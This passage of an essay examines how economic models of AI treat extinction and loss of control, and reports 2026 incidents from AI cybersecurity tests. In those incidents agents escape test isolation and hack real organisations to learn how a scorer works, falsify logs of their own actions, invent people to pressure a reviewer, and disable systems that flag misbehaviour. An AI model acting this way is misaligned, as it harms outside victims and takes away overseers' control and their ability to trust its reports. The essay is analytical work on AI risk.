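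Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than extra money does, because money is worth less and less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in this way. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the years a person can expect to live, discounted at Jones's rate, rise from 50 to 67. That alone would justify a 25% chance of extinction. With 10% growth as well, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 is 29%.

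This result assumes that extinction is no worse than everybody's individual deaths. Jones points out that many people think a 10% chance of losing all of humanity is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The planner in his model also can't delay AI, although Jones accepts that it might be best to wait until research has made it safer.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what society should spend on safety if somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway. The paper starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about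 0.3%.

How much of that $100,000 is worth spending depends on whether the spending works. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face the risk once. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from a range:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
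| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

At the baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. It also falls to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, because safety is then poor value, and to 12.5% if it would remove 80%, because less spending is needed. These figures give no weight to future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

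Optimal safety spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but in a third of them it is zero. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For instance, if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of the baseline 1%, with everything else unchanged, it would be too small to justify any spending. The model gives good reason to find out whether safety spending works, but a finance minister couldn't simply budget 8.1% of GDP for it.

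The risk in this model also combines misuse with loss of control. Gilson (2026), describing the research for Stanford's business school, says Jones's two worst cases are an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes people out, perhaps without malice. Vaccines would help only against the virus, so the total doesn't show how much to spend on control.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that, even without special concern for the distant future, standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them.

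### Takeover, misalignment and correction

Jones represents everything that could go wrong with a single probability. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first circulated in 2025, divide it into four. Their subject is transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. It arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂, after which people can no longer interfere. With probability p₃, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The probability of doom, which means extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then:

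p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Different combinations can produce similar totals. The probabilities below are three of the paper's illustrations, and the last column follows from them:

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

"Takeover" here means roughly what other writers call loss of control, and it happens even in the best outcome, where a benevolent AI runs a booming economy for people who can't overrule it. Growiec and Prettner think that explosive growth requires takeover. An economy needs management and politics, and if people keep doing these tasks, their slowness limits everything else. If they are right, the household in Korinek and Suh's model, which directs a fully automated economy growing by 18% a year, couldn't exist.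 But the argument depends on how often people need to make decisions. An owner who approved a budget once a year would hardly slow the economy, but she might not understand what she was approving.

Misalignment enters through the equation that, in the standard growth models, gives all output to the household. In Growiec and Prettner's version:

Change in capital = output − wear and tear − whatever the AI values

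If the AI values what people need, the equation is the same as the household's. If it values something else, it directs the output there, and people starve during an economic boom. The AI might also define human needs too narrowly. It could provide plenty of consumer goods but no fresh water, because nobody included water in its goal. Or it might define them too broadly and include something deadly, such as a blissful new drug. Adding these uses of output to a standard growth model takes only one more symbol.

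Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and γ (which they call θ) is 1.5. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, and would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes people relatively willing to gamble, they would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner compare such figures with the tiny sums the world spends on AI safety and call the underinvestment "colossal". However, the 87.5% figure is for removing the risk entirely, and no available spending is guaranteed to do that. Whether another billion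 dollars is worth spending depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Jones's model includes that effect, but theirs leaves it out.

### Why the acceptable risk varies so much

In Jones's model, a 4.9% chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for 10% growth when γ is 2. With the same γ, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a chance of about 0.001% for 30% growth. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about the value of survival.

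Jones sets the value of a year of life to match American data, at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level and measure today's consumption against that. Working backwards from their results, today's consumption comes out at about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like annual consumption in dollars compared with a minimum of one dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Recalculating their results with Jones's value of six gives very different answers:

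| γ | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Same growth and discounting, a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Jones's value may not be right for extinction. It comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks to their own lives, such as a dangerous job, and they may well care more about the survival of everyone they know. The conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe depends heavily on this choice and on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

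### What interest rates can reveal

Investors' beliefs might be a better source for the probabilities than an economist's guess. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, look for those beliefs in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the available information.) People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. Lenders therefore demand higher interest in both cases. In a textbook formula:

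Real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors come to expect 7% growth, the rate rises to 8%. It also rises to 8% if they still expect 2% growth but fear a 5% yearly chance of extinction.

Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low in early 2023, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument later that year in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Low rates are evidence against both extreme growth and extinction, but high rates wouldn't show whether investors expected people to control AI. They might not even mean that investors expected either outcome. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI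 Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because the richest will control the most AI labour. This competition alone raises interest rates substantially before the AI exists, and it doesn't depend on AI disobeying anyone.

More recent evidence is harder to fit into the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had taken those releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

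Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. That outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs the money from a bond, since bonds are worthless in both. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, such as AI's gains going to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or AI improving the government's finances and making its debt safer. They can't tell which is right, so bond prices suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously but don't show whether investors expect it to stay under control.

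### Between success and extinction

Most of these models have only two outcomes, one good and one fatal. A 2025 chart of future living standards from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reportedly has the same division, with one benign path and one that ends in extinction. Such a chart doesn't assume that AI stays controllable, but it omits outcomes in which people lose some control and survive.

Growiec and Prettner come closest to including such outcomes. One failure they describe is a gradual build-up of side effects from growth, including pollution, dangerous weapons and people's loss of purpose and influence. In another, the AI stops working, and people who depend on it have to rebuild with whatever skills they still have. But they don't calculate how much harm such a breakdown would do, and their equations represent the side effects as a chance of extinction that rises with consumption.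 In their main case, the planner would refuse transformative AI if that chance kept rising without limit. If it levelled off, the planner would accept a chance of up to about 0.009% a year.

Jones's utility formula can give a rough idea of how much harm a partial loss of control would do. In the earlier illustration, AI doubled a country's output from 100 to 200 but diverted most of what it made, which left people with 88. When γ is 2, utility is 6.5 if people receive all 200, about 5.9 if they receive 88, and zero if they are dead. The diversion therefore lowers utility about a tenth as much as extinction does. If it were ten times as likely, it would account for about as much expected harm, and a model that included only extinction would miss about half the total.

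That comparison counts only consumption. People would presumably also mind losing their say over the economy, even if they could still afford nearly as much as before. But the loss would be much smaller if they regained control after a few years. A model of partial loss would need to include how long it lasts and what makes recovery possible, such as staff who can still do the work by hand. In a model that contains only extinction, those staff have no value because nobody would survive to employ them.

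## Why public bodies and economists leave control out

Jones added extinction risk to a growth model with a single extra term, so difficulty doesn't explain why most economists leave it out. Public bodies and universities don't depend on selling AI projects to clients, so the commercial incentives of consultancies can't be the main reason. Other explanations are hard to test. If a labour ministry's report on AI never mentions control, someone can say that the ministry's job is to study jobs, but the omission itself may be the only evidence for that explanation. A record of how people chose what to study, and why, would be much better evidence.

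The OECD has published one such record. It summarizes what participants proposed and objected to when the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which had more than 65 members, met in June 2024 to plan its second year. The summary covers only one meeting, and the group was not typical, since one of its co-chairs, Stuart Russell, has long warned about loss of control. Still, it is relevant to most of the possible explanations.

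### Mandate

A public body's mandate can keep a subject out of its foresight. A budget office answers questions about revenue, and a central bank about prices. When one member of the OECD group asked for more attention to national security, the staff replied that defence lies outside the OECD's remit, which limited what it could recommend. That example is about defence rather than control of AI.

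The remit didn't rule out studying loss of control, and the co-chairs and staff suggested a project to explain the different sides of that debate to policymakers. A mandate also restricts the outcomes a body studies more than the causes it can consider. Central banks study wars and failed harvests because these affect prices, and a budget office could ask what would happen to tax revenue if companies had to switch off their AI for three months. The Dallas Fed reportedly included human extinction on a chart of living standards, so even a central bank can cover the subject.

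### Division of work

Participants at the OECD meeting warned against duplicating other people's work, and expected duplication to become harder to avoid as more countries set up AI safety institutes. One pointed out that the OECD's education directorate was already studying AI in education. The advice is sensible, but if economists and AI safety specialists each keep to their own subject, nobody studies what a loss of control would do to jobs.

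The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, has asked about AI's economic effects and its major risks in separate surveys. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and others to forecast GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation and wealth inequality. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, down from about 62% now. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that, with rapid progress, an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

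The economic forecasts don't show whether the economists allowed for such a catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. That leaves about a 10% chance of growth below 1%. A 5% chance of catastrophe would fit inside that 10%, so the range could be the same whether or not the economists had considered one.

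Organisations can avoid this separation, as the British government did in its 2026 scenarios.

### Time horizon

A study that ends in 2030 may leave out loss of control because its authors expect it later, if at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey gives this some support. The first two rows below are the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The third is a new calculation, which combines them using the 14% chance of rapid progress that economists gave in the other survey:

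| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 14% chance of rapid, otherwise slow | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

(The third row is rough. It mixes two groups of respondents and treats moderate progress as no more dangerous than slow progress. All three rows also include deaths from misuse, and leave out any loss of control that kills fewer people.)

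On these figures, at least nine-tenths of the century's risk comes after 2030. Someone writing about the next four years could reasonably call 0.2% small. But Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts to 2050, and Penn Wharton's productivity estimates run to 2075, so a short horizon doesn't explain why those studies leave control out. Steven Byrnes, the critic of economists' categories, wrote in a discussion under his essay that people routinely plan for the climate of 2050 or 2100, so expecting superintelligence in several decades instead of one wouldn't be a reason to ignore it.

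Smaller disasters could come sooner. The median expert in the risk survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of one by 2031. The most commonly expected causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, so a short time horizon is a better reason to omit loss of control than to omit accidents and misuse.

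### Method

One member of the OECD group wanted fewer scenarios about superintelligence and more about "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically while other things stay the same. For example, chatbots might become far more capable but still make things up. The member argued that this would make it easier to see the effects of each change and which policies are needed in response. Another member suggested concentrating on the risks with the most empirical support. Losing control of AI far more capable than today's would rank low by that standard, because nobody can observe it in advance.

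Some of the OECD's later scenarios, such as "Forgetful AI", look a lot like mediocre futures, though that doesn't show the suggestion inspired them. The same paper also describes superintelligence. A preference for modest futures needn't exclude failures of control, since Nova, in the Centre for Future Generations scenario, escapes without being superintelligent.

Economists have a different methodological reason. A model with too many variables is hard to solve or interpret, so they leave most things out. This doesn't explain why they leave out control in particular, since adding it to a model can take only one more term.

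Survey definitions can also exclude part of the control problem before anyone answers. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an AI capability as achieved only if a system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Under this rule, an impressive demonstration doesn't count as progress, and a system that could run a company brilliantly but defrauded it once a year might not count as able to run one. Respondents who imagined rapid progress were therefore forecasting GDP for a world in which AI had already become fairly dependable, although a system that behaved well while hiding its goals would still meet the definition.

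### Politics

Officials who write reports on AI may not want to frighten the public or undermine their own government's plans for growth. The OECD summary contains nothing that direct, but it shows how an organisation with many member governments handles disagreement. The co-chairs and staff proposed using formal OECD publications mainly where members agreed, and blog posts or working papers for more exploratory ideas. Loss of control would naturally fall among the exploratory ideas.

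That is good evidence that a need for agreement affects where a contested subject appears, but weaker evidence that it keeps the subject out altogether. The proposal treats working papers as suitable for exploratory material, yet the OECD published its trajectories to 2030 as a working paper and still left control out. The British government, meanwhile, published a scenario that could end with AI threatening human existence.

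Economists outside government also have to agree with one another to make a joint statement. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement's three points, as given in Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), mention "risks, including large-scale job displacement" and name no other risk.

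The organisers almost certainly knew about the risk of losing control of AI. One of them, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, and another, Anton Korinek, was on leave at the AI developer Anthropic. The signatories included sceptics of AI's economic promise, such as Daron Acemoglu. A short text about jobs and living standards was presumably easier for all of them to sign than one about AI escaping human control. But this is a guess, and the organisers may have thought that economists should speak about economics.

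### Belief

Authors may also leave out loss of control because they think it improbable. Several members of the OECD group said people already paid too much attention to predictions of doom or utopia from AGI, and one thought big technology companies often encouraged such talk to attract funding. Others wanted a separate programme of work on AGI, including the risk that people would struggle to keep control of it. Because members disagreed, thinking the risk improbable explains some members' choices better than it explains the group's.

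Surveys of AI researchers are similarly mixed. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the main concern. That doesn't show that they think the threat negligible, because a researcher can worry most about fake news, which she sees every day, and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that even experts are often sceptical of research on alignment and catastrophic risk.

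A panel of 272 experts was much more pessimistic in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, judging that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation as a whole. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but it could easily be far above the 16% implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for an event that needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses.

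In 2022 the median AI researcher surveyed gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. Differences like this are a reason not to rely heavily on any one survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers depend on who takes part and how researchers word the questions.

The evidence about economists is thinner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between economists, computer scientists and people working in AI companies or policy. That finding covers the panel's first three surveys, which came before the questions about catastrophe, so it doesn't establish that economists share the AI experts' view of the danger. But the institute also reports that some economists raised existential risk from AI when explaining their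 GDP forecasts in writing, so at least those economists hadn't dismissed the possibility.

A belief that the risk is low could more easily justify leaving it out of a study to 2030 than a study to 2050. The rough calculation above gives a 1.6% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and Jones's case for heavy spending on safety starts from a 1% risk of extinction. Such a catastrophe is less bad than extinction, but an economist who accepted these numbers would need some other reason to ignore it.

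### What economists say about publishing

Academic economists also have to get their work past referees. A commenter on Jan Kulveit's essay on AGI economics calls publishing papers on transformative AI "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors prefer to avoid risk. The commenter adds that small changes to established models are much easier to publish but probably end up irrelevant or misleading. A commenter on Byrnes's essay says that fellow economists typically hold an "unspoken assumption" that AI will always be a tool in people's hands.

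Both comments are almost certainly by Jakub Growiec, because each presents the hardware-software framework as the writer's own. In *The Hardware-Software Framework* (Growiec, 2025), he introduces himself as a professor at SGH Warsaw School of Economics. The comments therefore count as a single source. He is not a neutral one, because he calls himself a doomer and his framework is the kind of unfamiliar set-up that he says reviewers reject.

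He has some support. Another commenter under Byrnes's essay, who also claims to be an economist, says the profession trains people to think of capital as something that makes workers more productive, so they are slow to see what AGI could do. In the online discussion *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, a psychologist who spent four years in an economics department says the field is preoccupied with getting clever theorems and quantitative results into a few top journals. But a reader of Byrnes's essay replies that most academics, not just economists, doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade, and that a growing number of economists now study transformative AI.

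This testimony comes from people who chose to join discussions of essays critical of economics. It can show that some economists find the subject hard to publish, but not how often journals reject it or whether the rejected papers were any good. Measuring this difficulty would require rejection rates for papers on loss of control and for comparable papers on ordinary automation.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites Jones's paper on growth and existential risk, published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Editors therefore don't always refuse the topic, but this doesn't contradict Growiec, because Jones was already a prominent growth theorist and he added one risk to a familiar kind of model, which is close to the safe route Growiec describes.

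### Stated reasons and inferred ones

People at the OECD meeting gave division of work, a preference for modest scenarios, the need for agreement and doubts about AGI as reasons for choosing some subjects or formats over others. This is direct evidence for all four explanations, but the participants were discussing a future programme of work, not explaining why a finished report had left control out.

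Direct evidence for the mandate explanation exists only in defence. The time-horizon explanation fits experts' probabilities, but that shows only that the reports' writers could have reasoned this way. The only evidence that officials avoid the subject for fear of alarming the public or contradicting a growth policy is the omission itself. Researchers could test these explanations by interviewing the people who wrote the reports, as the RAND team questioned the Army's officers, and by comparing the terms of reference and early drafts with the published versions.

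## What recent incidents and tests show about control

Until the summer of 2026, an author who left out loss of control because it seemed improbable could say there was little sign of it outside experiments. Then, within ten days in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents targeting strangers on the internet, and Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic were all testing how well AI can attack computers, and some of the agents they had assigned to hack practice targets went after real ones.

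### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. It intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and some that turned out to be impossible.

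The agents got round their isolation, found one another and set up a shared message board. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Such behaviour belongs near the bottom of the Security axis that the British government had published a month earlier.

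The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. The attack seems to have started as an attempt to pass a test, but OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting passwords for the group. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused.

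An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand its importance, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the runs, and a day later they connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. That attack had mostly ended about a week earlier, on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish.

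OpenAI says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The outside researchers didn't check the claim. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

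### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were supposed to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network and were told they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

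The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model stopped of its own accord once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

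The earliest of these runs dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but the runs they recorded had already ended, so nobody had interrupted the attacks as they happened.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it found no model pursuing a goal of its own. That description is fair for a model that sincerely mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in two of its four runs the model didn't even rationalise that the company was part of the exercise.

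### The British test runs

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so these agents didn't need to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

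Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which is 21% of that model's 43 runs. But some later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one, so the runs weren't independent, and 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could succeed only by exceeding its task. Agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs. AISI found no resulting harm, and it can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

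| Tests by | First activity | Discovery | How people found out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Message board in May, attack on Hugging Face in July | 19–20 July | A security alert | Staff stopped the tests |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | A review of old transcripts | The runs had already finished |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving its systems | Staff stopped every run within an hour |

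None of the three organisations reports difficulty switching the agents off, but they took between three days and about three months to notice that they needed to. A forecast that relies on people being able to override AI also relies on them finding out in time.

Anthropic found about one bad run in 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. They looked for somewhat different things under very different conditions, so neither figure can go directly into an economic model as the yearly chance that control will fail.

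### What the incidents cost the developers

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company says this work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. In an interview quoted on the blog thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said another reason for slowing down was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

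A second pause followed in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an incident on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment, and reports in its headline that the company's kill switch failed. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that other agents had exceeded their instructions while searching American government websites. OpenAI expects that it will need to pause again as AI develops.

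OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It has since introduced a central system that can stop any research model within 35 seconds. If that system fails, the most advanced models stop working until it recovers. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* points out that online browsing helps make agents more capable, so training without it sacrifices some capability. OpenAI built an offline imitation of the internet to make up for some of the loss.

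To keep control, OpenAI also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had reportedly shown more deception than its predecessors in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*).

These are significant burdens for one company, but the pauses alone, which lasted about three weeks in total, would hardly affect a GDP forecast. If the whole industry had stopped for that long and never caught up, Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year productivity gain would fall from 0.66% to about 0.656%, assuming the gain builds up evenly. Lasting restrictions could have a much larger effect. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its customers may eventually need something similar for the agents they use.

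### Reasons not to read too much into this

The testers had made bad behaviour more likely than usual. They chose models that are good at hacking, told them to hack, removed safeguards and sometimes set them impossible tasks. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. The damage was also limited. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it did so after investigating its own failures.

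Other incidents happened outside hacking tests. In July OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which it had seen during limited, monitored use inside the company. In October it reported that agents doing ordinary internal programming had weakened a system for detecting misbehaviour and turned off its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company didn't yet have "a satisfying explanation". OpenAI named no outside victims, but an office that uses AI to write software is much closer than a hacking test to the conditions the economic forecasts describe.

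Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations were slow to adapt. They think people can control AI without first perfecting its alignment, by using audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, much as they do with other dangerous technology. Businesses also have reason to avoid AI they can't control because it makes too many expensive mistakes.

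Much of what happened in 2026 fits this argument. The failures included open internet connections, missing monitors and warnings that didn't reach the right people, and the organisations are fixing them with fairly conventional engineering. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, takes a similar view of the causes in a lawsuit against OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as dismissing "science fiction fantasies" and blaming a company culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge. If Bonta is right, the failures are easier to prevent, but that is no reason to assume that companies will prevent them.

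Slow adoption offers less protection against incidents like these, because the agents did their damage from inside laboratories before any customer had adopted the models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last.

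### How close this came to loss of control

None of these incidents was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because people regained control without extreme cost. The Report's three conditions for losing control are an AI system's ability, inclination and opportunity to escape it. In February, the Report found only early signs of the ability.

The July incidents are fairly strong evidence that agents can now get round some technical restrictions, particularly when they work together. The evidence about inclination is mixed, since the agents mostly broke limits to finish assigned tasks and some refused to join in. The testers supplied much of the opportunity. An agent would need much more than this to survive a determined attempt to shut it down, and these reports don't establish that future systems will manage it.

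The strong form of the control assumption, that AI obeys its owners however capable it becomes, is much harder to defend after July. Some of the world's most capable models disobeyed or misread the limits of their tasks without their developers knowing. The evidence is more consistent with the weak form, that failures will be small and that people will notice and correct them. The failures were small relative to an economy, and people did correct them, though sometimes months late and with help from luck and one careful volunteer.

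The normal-technology argument supports the weak form, but it still implies that control costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. An economist who agrees with them should include the wages for that work in the forecast, along with the income from what the AI produces.

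## Risks and policies that drop out when control is assumed

A forecast that ignores the cost of control will be too high. A study that ignores failures of control can also give the wrong advice, because nobody prepares for an event that is missing from every scenario. Leaving out these failures removes the whole purpose of some policies, while others remain, often in a weaker form, because they also help against hackers or power cuts.

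### Which risks disappear

If AI always obeys, no system hides its goals from its operators or secretly damages their work. Constant obedience also rules out a sudden takeover, in which systems seize power before anyone can respond, perhaps after years of good behaviour.

Accidents among interacting agents can happen even when every agent does what its owner asked. Suppose supermarkets and flour mills all leave their orders to AI agents. One shop's agent detects low stock and orders extra. The mills' agents respond to the surge by rationing deliveries, and the other shops' agents respond to the rationing by ordering a month's supply. The shops run out of flour by lunchtime.

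| Risk | Possible if every AI system obeys its owner? | Effect of assuming control |
|---|---|---|
| AI deceives or sabotages its operators | No | Removes it |
| Sudden takeover by AI | No | Removes it |
| Accidents among interacting agents | Yes | Hides it if the study considers one system at a time |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Hides it if the study takes for granted that people stay in charge |
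| Misuse | Yes | Leaves it in |
| Job loss and inequality | Yes | Leaves them in |
| Concentration of power among AI owners | Yes | Leaves it in |

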